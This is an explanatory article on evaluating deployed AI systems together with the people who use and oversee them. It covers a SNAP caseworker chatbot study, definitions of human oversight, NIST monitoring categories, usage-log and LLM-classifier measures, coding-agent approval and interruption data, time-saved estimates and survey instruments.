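# Evaluating how people work with deployed AI systems: user experience, friction and human oversight

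## What is being evaluated when people work with an AI system after launch?

Evaluating deployed AI systems means measuring how they perform once people use them for real work. A *deployed system* is an AI system in at least partial real use, together with the people and the workflow around it. Those people greatly affect the results because they write the prompts, read the answers and correct some of them. In many organisations, someone is also responsible for stopping the system when it goes wrong. Before release, developers usually test a model on its own by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. Evaluation after launch covers the model, the people and the workflow together. Its methods come from psychology, human–computer interaction and decades of research on how operators supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industry.

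### One client's question

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its rules are complicated, and many applicants get help from caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, who may have to know a dozen or more such programmes. Suppose a client asks whether the cost of travelling to a medical appointment counts as a deduction. The caseworker is unsure and asks a chatbot, which answers yes. That answer is right for an older client on Social Security but wrong for a client under 60 with no legal disability. The caseworker may or may not check the answer before advising the client. In this example, that advice is the final decision, although a government official later rules on the application.

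Nava, an American public benefit corporation, built a chatbot for this job, and two studies have evaluated the idea. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) covers the same experiment and a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers had access to the live tool. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, so the pilot results are partly the developer's own account.

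Most of the field's terms apply to this exchange. An *override* is a human decision that rejects or changes the system's output, such as the caseworker giving the client a different answer from the chatbot's. If the caseworker has good reason to doubt the chatbot but repeats its answer anyway, they show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Telling a good override from a bad one requires *ground truth*, the independently established right answer. Gosciak and colleagues established it by having two SNAP quality-control experts confirm each answer separately.

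### Four measurements that can disagree

The system's accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain. Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the experiment's multiple-choice questions correctly. When the researchers asked it 89 of those questions in open-ended form, which is closer to how a caseworker would ask them, its accuracy fell to 76%.

Evaluations can also measure how accurate the person and system are together. Gosciak and colleagues gave each caseworker 45 questions, with suggestions written in advance rather than produced by a live chatbot. Between 53% and 100% of the suggestions were correct. Caseworkers without suggestions averaged 49%. Those with a poor chatbot (53–73% correct) averaged 57%, those with a middling one (80–93%) 73%, and those with a nearly flawless one (96–100%) 76%. The suggestions therefore helped considerably, but the last improvement in the chatbot raised caseworkers'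 accuracy by only about three points. The exact size of that step is uncertain because only 17 people saw the middling version. It is clearer that correct suggestions did not always lead to correct answers, since caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct still got only 65% of the hard questions right.

Evaluations also examine what the system is like to use. The evidence comes from *usage logs*, the automatic record of what users and the system did (prompts, edits, approvals, interruptions), and from *self-report*, what people say in a survey, diary or interview about their own use, time saved or satisfaction. In the experiment, accuracy rose by 21 points on average with suggestions, but the work felt about the same. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. About 56% of the assisted caseworkers reported high or very high mental effort, compared with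 61% of the others, which was not a statistically significant difference.

The pilot results were less favorable. Chen and colleagues found that about 65% of caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending 14 prompts each on average, and that use declined over the weeks. The Net Promoter Score, the share of users who would recommend a product minus the share who would warn colleagues off it, was 11. Some of the reasons for these results were *friction points*, steps at which working with the system takes the user's time or effort, lowers their confidence, or makes them give up. Nava PBC lists several: some staff checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the tool existed, it had no information on nearby shelters, and people feared passing on outdated rules because the answers had no date.

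The remaining measurement is how well people check the system's output. Gosciak and colleagues' design also serves as a *planted-error test*, in which evaluators slip known faulty outputs into a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. On the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time with no suggestion, about 20% with a wrong one and 73% with a correct one. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, which means that many of the people it misled would have answered correctly without it.

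The same figures give rough estimates of two rates that matter throughout the study of oversight. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes. A caseworker who saw a correct suggestion and still answered wrongly must have rejected it, so the false alarm rate here was about 27%. The catch rate was at least 20%, and perhaps higher, since some caseworkers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong option. Participants' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

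### When a check counts as oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

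Because this definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", an organisation has to assign it explicitly by naming the people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. An *overseer* is a person with that assignment. A caseworker who happens to notice a bad answer has done something useful, but becomes an overseer only when checking the chatbot is part of the job, with the time and authority to do it. Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers partly because trained professionals can keep wrong answers from reaching clients. That is a reasonable hope, but an evaluator still has to find out whether catching wrong answers is part of the caseworkers' job.

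Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where people do the work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people watch that work and can step in. One person can hold both roles. Oversight can happen in real time, as when a caseworker corrects an answer before the client hears it. It can also happen more slowly, as when a manager reads a month of logs, finds that the chatbot keeps getting one deduction wrong, and has the developer fix it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. They also add a compliance layer for people who enforce contracts and regulations such as the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

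They also rank levels of effectiveness by how demanding they are. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, people detect individual errors. The most demanding level is synergy, where people intervene on bad outputs, trust good ones, and at best do better than either person or machine alone. The caseworkers with the nearly flawless chatbot fell well short of synergy, since they scored 76%, far below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

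### Why tests before launch leave this open

Part of the problem is that test tasks can differ from real work. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rates automated benchmarks as less effective for evaluations with a human in the loop. Including people in the test only partly solves this. Gosciak and colleagues describe their test conditions as almost ideal because the caseworkers did not have to write prompts and experts had picked the best-worded suggestions. Participants thought only about half the questions resembled their daily work.

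The pressure of real work is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. Participants have only one task, and even so 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. Staff at work have a queue of tasks. Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, and to long periods of passive monitoring, which people do poorly.

Habits change too, and here the problem has a precise form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, compare outcomes at the same moment *t* under different histories of use. The immediate effect $\delta_t$ is the difference between receiving assistance for the first time at *t* and never having had it. The habituation effect $\Delta_t$ is the difference between having had assistance all along and receiving it for the first time at *t*. The global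 effect, which is what an employer wants to know, is their sum:

$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t$$

If a tool raises accuracy by 20 points at first, but users then grow more trusting and lose 15 of those points, a one-day trial would show a gain of 20 while the office would end up with a gain of 5. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares people whose tool is taken away after long use with colleagues who never had it. A negative value means that skills have declined.

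Few randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions examine real-world use or effects over time. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 such trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 68 (24.8%) took place in real-world settings, and only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the assistance ended. The median participant made 28 decisions, perhaps a morning's work in some jobs. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials and extracted their data, which one researcher then corrected. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by errors in this process.

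The setting a system works in also changes. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that recommends a Swiss canton for each newly recognised refugee household. Placement officers could accept or override each recommendation. Earlier estimates of the benefit had all come from backtests, which rerun an algorithm on past cases and so cannot fully capture how staff respond. In the trial, half of about 2,000 cases got a recommendation optimised for employment, and the other half got a recommendation for a random canton within the same quotas. Officers did not know which type they were seeing. They followed 97% of the recommendations, with no detectable difference between the two groups. The *approval rate*, the share of outputs that a reviewer lets through, therefore did not indicate whether a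 recommendation was good.

Employment records showing the actual outcomes took three years to arrive. For refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, it was 3.9 percentage points, on a base of 22.3% of months in work. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to the pandemic, which disrupted the labour-market patterns in the training data even though the team retrained the models roughly every quarter. They had not planned to compare the years, but the result fits their separate finding that the models' rankings predicted employment poorly in the early period.

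Sometimes the system itself changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at NIST workshops in 2025 named rapid vendor releases as an obstacle to monitoring, because new features arrive before anyone has worked out how to check them.

### What practitioners told NIST

Their document, NIST AI 800-4, appeared in March 2026 and is the broadest survey of the difficulties so far. It came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 from outside government and one with 157 attendees. Rao and colleagues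 derived six categories of monitoring from this material. The right-hand column applies each to the caseworkers' chatbot.

| Category | What it asks | In the caseworker example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are answers on deductions right after a rule change? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does the chatbot respond while the client waits? |
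| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Do caseworkers notice wrong answers? Where do they give up? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Could someone tamper with the source documents? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does the handling of client data meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do more eligible households get food assistance? |

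Human factors drew the widest range of complaints. Participants thought organisations underuse telemetry, the data a product automatically sends back about its use. Logs also leave users' intent unclear. If a caseworker asks about medical deductions and then stops typing, the log doesn't show whether the answer settled the matter or the caseworker gave up and opened the official website. Rao and colleagues cite a similar limit in Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations in aggregate, which cannot establish for certain what a user wanted.

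Participants also thought there was too little research on the feedback between people and AI systems. As users get used to a tool, they change how they work, which changes the inputs the tool receives and the faults that come to light. Evaluators could ask users, but one participant expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only the unhappy to reply. Under functionality, Rao and colleagues also list a shortage of good ground-truth data, without which evaluators cannot tell who was right, even from a complete log.

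This is evidence of what practitioners worry about. Two reviewers sorted workshop notes and excerpts from papers into themes, but nobody measured how often these problems occur. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect. The difference could equally come from their search, which began with five papers on post-deployment monitoring and followed citations from there, so it may have missed relevant psychology research that uses other terms.

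Human factors is a broad category that includes both how well people and an AI system work together and whether human oversight serves its purpose. These need separate evaluation in any deployment, because a reviewer can do better on one and worse on the other. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right. A reviewer who approves everything passes on 950 right answers and catches none of the 50 errors. A more sceptical reviewer corrects 40 of the errors but also spoils 60 right answers, and so passes on 930 right answers. The sceptical reviewer is much the better safeguard but has the lower score. Which reviewer an organisation should prefer depends on what those 40 errors would have done to the people who received them.

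## What can usage logs show, and what do they miss?

Usage logs usually take less effort to collect than an evaluator's other evidence, and they cover everyone who used the system, including people who would never answer a survey. To calculate a measure from a log, an analyst has to choose how to group the events and which count to divide by which, and both choices affect the result.

Much of the best evidence concerns coding agents, AI systems that edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Their logs divide naturally into turns and sessions. A *turn* lasts from a user's prompt until the agent stops working, and a *session* is a series of turns. Researchers can also see whether the programmer commits the agent's code to the project's permanent record.

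### From events to rates

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | People with at least one event in the period | People with access (for an adoption rate) | One stray click counts as much as a day's work |
| Retention | Members of a starting group who are active again later | Everyone in the starting group | The task may simply be rare |
| Acceptance | Suggestions the user takes | Suggestions shown | Users also accept things they haven't checked |
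| Edits after acceptance | Accepted lines the user later changes or deletes | All accepted lines | Some edits are a matter of taste |
| Retries | Prompts that repeat or rephrase an earlier request | All prompts | A repeat may come from a new case |
| Abandonment | Sessions the user leaves without a result | Sessions started, or only those that hit trouble | Some people leave because they have their answer |
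| Interruptions | Turns the user stops midway | All turns | Long turns give more chances to interrupt |
| Approvals | Requested actions the user lets through | Actions for which the system asked permission | Actions approved automatically drop out of both counts |

The caseworkers who checked benefits only once or twice a month would count as lost users under a weekly retention measure, even if the chatbot served them well every time.

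The choice of denominator can change which of two tools looks better. Suppose tool A shows 1,000 suggestions, and users accept 300 and leave 240 of those unedited. Tool B shows 400, and users accept 200 and leave 140 of those unedited. Suggestions accepted without edits make up a larger share of accepted suggestions for tool A (80% against 70%), but a larger share of all suggestions shown for tool B (35% against 24%). The second measure is the relevant one for judging how much of the user's attention a tool wastes.

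Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who had opted into public logging. They call a session *vibe coding* if the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and collaborative if the person wrote a larger part of it. Programmers committed 65.0% of the agent's lines when vibe coding and 55.9% when collaborating, but the median cost per 100 committed lines was $2.71 for vibe coding and $0.92 for collaboration. An automatic scanner also found that vibe-coded commits introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. Baumann and colleagues point out that programmers may have kept more of the agent's lines because the code was better or because they scrutinized it less. The security figures make less scrutiny hard to rule out.

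Even the share of the agent's code that people keep depends on how the analyst counts it. In this dataset, people kept 59.4% of all the code the agent wrote, or 65.4% if the analyst leaves out lines that the agent itself overwrote. The figure has also changed as the dataset grew. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites 44%, from an earlier analysis of 6,000 sessions.

The choice of numerator can matter more. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After 45.7% of turns, once the agent had finished, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of users' objections.

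### Language models as readers

Clicks and line counts don't show what a conversation was about or whether it went well. A person could judge both by reading it, but people can't read a million conversations, so companies now use language models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, called facets, such as what task the user brought. Software turns the answers into numerical vectors and groups similar ones. A model then writes a title and summary for each group, and the tool arranges the groups in a hierarchy from broad categories to narrow ones. Analysts see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

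To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but little evidence that it can make subtler judgments. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures don't apply to questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which the original paper never validated. An evaluator looking for friction points would mostly ask questions of that sort.

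Validation on real conversations usually means comparing the model's labels with human ones. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had a model label whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot completed their tasks. Two people who labelled a sample of conversations agreed with each other on only 62%, for a kappa of 0.25. The model's kappa was 0.29 with one of them and 0.12 with the other. The sample deliberately over-represented rare labels. Across ordinary traffic, the model's estimated agreement with the two people was 72% and 81%. Still, if two careful readers can't agree on whether a task was completed,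 there is no firm ground truth to check the model's labels against. Hicke and Tomlinson treated "completion" mainly as a sign that the user had a concrete task, because many "incomplete" conversations in a second, public dataset contained little more than a greeting.

A model's labels for sessions can sometimes be checked against independent records in the log. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, compared the model's labels with automatic records of file changes. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. There is no equivalent record of whether advice was useful.

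Classifier errors also tend to go in one direction, so a larger sample doesn't cancel them out. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand. The classifier's most common error was marking a personal conversation as work, which it did 15 times. Uncorrected, this error would inflate estimates of how much people use ChatGPT for their jobs.

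The wording of a question can also bias the results. If a facet asks what went wrong in each conversation and offers no "nothing" option, the model will report a problem in every one. Anthropic therefore advises against using such facets to draw conclusions about harm, and recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is. This advice comes partly from a 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, designed their own studies of Claude conversations. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because staff strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. The partners had tested their questions on WildChat,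 a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

### What privacy protection removes

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves private details out of both its answers and the group summaries. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information. These protections also remove evidence that evaluators need, such as a serious failure that affected six people or a friction point peculiar to one small organisation. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour. Anthropic's own safety investigations run without the minimum group size, under restricted access. The published studies that use Clio on chat conversations also leave out business accounts, so they miss much of the workplace use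 that an employer would want to know about.

This loss of detail doesn't guarantee privacy, either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) defeated the layered protections on a local copy of the system, and they argue that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough. However, outside auditors hired to attack the pilot's published data could not identify anyone.

Even full transcripts would not establish what users wanted. When a caseworker asks the same question twice, a classifier cannot reliably distinguish a poor first answer from a second client with the same problem. Studies also differ in how they treat conversations with no clear purpose. The Claude Code study excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal from its success rates, while the Copilot study included such conversations. Excluding them makes the system look better without any change in what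 users experienced.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

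Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they check each action in advance, whereas experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users supervise differently rather than less. Anthropic also advises policymakers against requiring human approval of every action. Its explanation should be tested carefully because it sells the product.

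An interruption rate per turn will rise if turns get longer, even if the user is no more watchful. The study of 400,000 sessions found about 5 actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users differed by that much, an interruption in 5% of new users' turns would be one per 100 actions, and an interruption in 9% of experienced users' turns would be 0.75 per 100, so the rate per action would fall with experience. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but the published rates can't rule out such a fall.

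Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the per-turn figures, because it covers a different population and counts interventions per session rather than per turn. But it shows how easily one company's logs can support both the claim that people step in more and the claim that they step in less.

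People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. The analysis was published on February 18, 2026, and covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Hicke and Tomlinson found such a pattern among roughly 12,000 Copilot users. Heavy users stood out early on, and individuals changed little over six months. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. Copilot in 2024 was a consumer chatbot and may be a poor guide to coding agents, but if the same pattern held in Claude Code, much of the apparent learning would be a selection effect.

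Anthropic lists two further possibilities. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people changing a setting they never wanted, since the product starts everyone on manual approval.

Users don't always interrupt an agent because they caught a mistake. When Claude classified the reasons, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

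SWE-chat provides the best outside support for Anthropic's interpretation. Users there pushed back on roughly 46% of turns, whether they wrote much of the code themselves or left nearly all of it to the agent. People who delegate everything evidently still read at least some of the output, but they also let through more security flaws per line, so frequent objections don't guarantee that they catch the important problems. The two sources disagree about how often the agent asks for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, while in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The SWE-chat figures make it look less safe to rely on the agent to flag its own doubts.

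The logs are evidence against the simplest worry, that people turn on auto-approval and stop paying attention. They don't show whether people supervise as effectively as before. To find out, an analyst would need to follow the same people over time, count interruptions per action within auto-approved sessions, and establish which turns contained errors in order to calculate the share of errors people catch.

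### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Logs might also help show how much time the tool saves, which matters to employers. Randomised trials can measure this, but they are becoming expensive as people grow less willing to work without AI. In February 2026 Amy Deng of METR tried a cheaper method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of METR's technical staff had produced in January.

The method has four steps:

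1. Estimate the time each person spent with the AI that day. Deng divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several sessions were running.
2. Shorten the transcripts. One model (GPT-4o) summarised the agent's actions and kept the code changes intact.
3. Estimate the time without AI. Another model (GPT-5) judged which requests had succeeded, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results. The instructions excluded failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent had introduced itself.
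4. Divide the estimated time without AI by the time with it.

If someone typed messages in 12 ten-minute windows, or two hours, and the judge estimated the successful work at eight hours, the time savings factor for that day would be 4.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated another 8 from the finished code changes and issue descriptions alone. On average, the judge came within a factor of two to three of the human figure. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, so the judge was much better at ranking tasks by size than at estimating exact times. Deng did not separately check whether the judge could tell successful work from failed work.

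The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while everyone else averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This might mean running agents in parallel saves a lot of time, but it might also mean people fill the extra capacity with less important work.

Deng calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, mainly because people do things with AI that they otherwise wouldn't bother to do. One staff member labelled 8 code changes and counted 3.5 of them as work of this kind, which made up about 47% of the estimated time. Optional work that would take eight hours without AI is worth less than eight hours to the employer. People also choose tasks on which they expect the AI to help, and they are often faster at their own speciality than the generic engineer on whom the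 judge's estimates are based. For most of the validation sample, the judge's time estimates were longer than the humans'. When Deng asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, every answer was below the method's central estimate.

Time spent outside Claude Code is another reason to expect a lower figure across the whole working day. For example, someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. The bound is "soft" because AI might instead help even more with work outside Claude Code, though Deng thought that unlikely for these seven people.

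The method counts time in a way that can both overstate and understate the time saved. If a programmer spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing a message, that time counts as zero, which inflates the savings. A single short message counts as ten minutes of work, even if the programmer sends it and goes to lunch. The first error is more worrying because it leaves out time spent checking, so people who check most carefully would appear to save the most time.

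The research organisation Epoch AI has since applied a version of the method to OpenAI's public Codex repository. Three models from different companies estimated how long each merged change would have taken without AI. They ranked the changes almost identically (correlations of 0.95 to 0.98), but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of core contributors' working days included work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI, too, treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved. Estimates from the same model seem usable for comparing one period with another, but a figure such as "13 times faster" needs much more support.

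### Silence, absence and targets

METR's judge tended to count a task as a success when the user quit without complaining. Most log measures rely on some version of this assumption, because satisfied users and users who have given up both stop typing. One remedy is to require positive evidence, as the study of 400,000 sessions did by counting a session as a "verified success" only if tests passed, code was committed, the user explicitly confirmed success, or there was similarly clear evidence. Sessions with apparent novices met this standard 15% of the time, though the model rated 77% of them at least partly successful. The true rate could be anywhere between the two. The stricter measure is also biased in its own way. People in management jobs had the highest verified success rate, and Anthropic suggests this may just be because managers are more likely to say when they have got what they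 asked for.

Usage logs don't record work done outside the tool. An overseer who reads every line of an agent's changes in another program leaves the same log as one who never looks at them. Anthropic has this problem with customers who build their own agents on its models. It estimated that 73% of these agents' actions had a human in the loop in some way, but its classifier sometimes wrongly detected human involvement, and its logs didn't include reviews that took place later in a customer's own system.

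People who stop using a tool are missing too, and they are probably the ones it worked worst for. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with apparent novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. If those novices don't come back, the average success rate rises. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much missing sessions could affect their results. A model had rated the sessions in their data 73.2 out of 100 for success on average. If the logs had missed abandoned sessions that deserved a zero, and these made up 10% of the total, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. The same problem affects comparisons between long-time and new users, such as those in Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026). The news site The Decoder notes that early adopters were probably more technically skilled to begin with, and that those still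 using Claude after a year have likely settled on tasks it does well.

Logs become even less reliable when employees know that their employer is tracking their AI use. In May, Fortune (2026) described an internal leaderboard at Meta that ranked about 85,000 workers by the number of tokens, or small chunks of text, that their AI tools processed. The total passed 60 trillion in 30 days. Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching anyway. By July, according to Fortune (2026), the companies had scrapped their tracking because employees were running bots on useless tasks to improve their rankings. An analyst who later studied those logs without knowing about the leaderboards would mistake the changes in token use for a surge and collapse in enthusiasm.

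## What can surveys, diaries and interviews tell, and how far can they be trusted?

Surveys, diaries and interviews collect explanations, opinions and estimates that usage logs don't record. For example, a caseworker can often explain why they stopped typing. How far to trust an answer depends largely on what the person has to do to produce it. Most people can easily say whether a tool annoys them, but they have to rely on memory to say how often they used it last month, and on imagination to say how long that month's work would have taken without it.

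### Scoring four common questionnaires

Evaluators often use standard questionnaires so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. The table works through an invented example of four.

| Questionnaire | Answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System Usability Scale | Ten statements rated 1–5: 4, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 2, 4, 2 | Subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer (total 16) and subtract each even-numbered answer from 5 (total 16); (16 + 16) × 2.5 | 80 out of 100 |
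| NASA-TLX | Six ratings from 0 to 100, with weights in brackets: mental demand 80 (5), physical demand 5 (0), time pressure 60 (3), poor performance 30 (2), effort 70 (4), frustration 55 (1) | Multiply each rating by its weight, add them up (975) and divide by 15 | 65 out of 100 |
| Net Promoter Score | 40 people rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the tool: 14 answer 9–10, 16 answer 7–8, 10 answer 0–6 | 35% promoters − 25% detractors | 10, on a scale from −100 to 100 |
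| Trust in automation scale | Five statements of distrust rated 1–7: 2, 2, 3, 4, 2; seven of trust: 5, 4, 5, 6, 5, 5, 6 | Subtract each distrust answer from 8 (total 27), add the trust answers (36) and divide by 12 | 5.25 out of 7 |

John Brooke created the System Usability Scale in 1986 as a quick measure of how usable people find a system. Its ten statements are alternately favourable and unfavourable, so the scoring treats odd and even answers differently. The average score across hundreds of studies is about 68, so 80 is a good result, but it doesn't mean that 80% of users succeeded. None of the statements concerns whether the output is correct, so a chatbot that gives wrong answers in clear prose could score very well.

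Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) in the 1980s to measure how demanding people find a task. People rate six demands, and the ratings are weighted using 15 paired choices, in which the person picks whichever of two demands contributed more to the workload. Many researchers skip the weighting and take a plain average, which can give a different score, so scores are comparable only between studies that used the same version. An overseer's workload may fall because errors have become easier to spot or because the overseer has stopped looking for them, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat a low score as a success.

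The Net Promoter Score comes from marketing. Fred Reichheld, a business consultant, proposed it in 2003 as a way to predict a company's growth from its customers' loyalty. It fits poorly when an employer has chosen the tool, and it is a very noisy measure in small groups. If $p$ is the share of promoters, $d$ the share of detractors and $n$ the number of respondents, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p + d - (p - d)^2}{n}}$$

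For the 40 people in the table this is about 12 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 24 points either way. About 40 caseworkers used Nava's chatbot in the pilot, so even if they all answered, its score of 11 is weak evidence of what a larger group would think.

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the trust scale in 2000 to measure people's trust in an automated system. Evaluators sometimes use it to measure reliance, although people may rely on a system they distrust if they have no time to check it. More trust is better only if the system deserves it, though other evaluators assume it always is. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether trust is higher where the system is more accurate, which was hardly the case in the SNAP experiment.

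### Who answers, and what they remember

People who answer a survey about an AI tool tend to be heavy users of it. Anthropic (2026) matched about 9,700 responses to its Economic Index Survey with respondents' usage data, excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic says the sample doesn't represent the general population. A survey sent only to current users also misses people who have stopped using the tool, as usage logs do.

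Memory is a separate source of error. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 estimates of how closely self-reported use matched logged use. The correlation was about 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. Questionnaires about problematic use had a weaker correlation with logged use, about 0.25. These studies covered phones, social media and similar technology. Nobody has assembled comparable evidence for AI tools, but there's little reason to expect people to remember their prompts better than their screen time.

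Diaries reduce the problem by shortening the period people have to recall. Participants make an entry after each use, at the end of the day or when their phone prompts them, as British civil servants did in some form during a trial of Microsoft's Copilot. This works only if they make the entries on time. Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002), in *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*, gave people with chronic pain paper diaries with a hidden sensor that recorded when they were opened. The patients reported making 90% of the entries on schedule, but the sensor data showed that the figure was 11%. An electronic diary with automatic timestamps mostly solves this, though keeping any diary of a tool's mistakes may make people look for mistakes more carefully than usual.

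### Questions that favour an answer

People also tend to give the answer they think someone wants, and a questionnaire can encourage this. Anthropic wrote its *Claude at Work Survey* for its own engineers and researchers, and the first item is the respondent's name. Employees are telling their employer how well its product works for them, so anyone who finds it useless has a reason to soften their answers.

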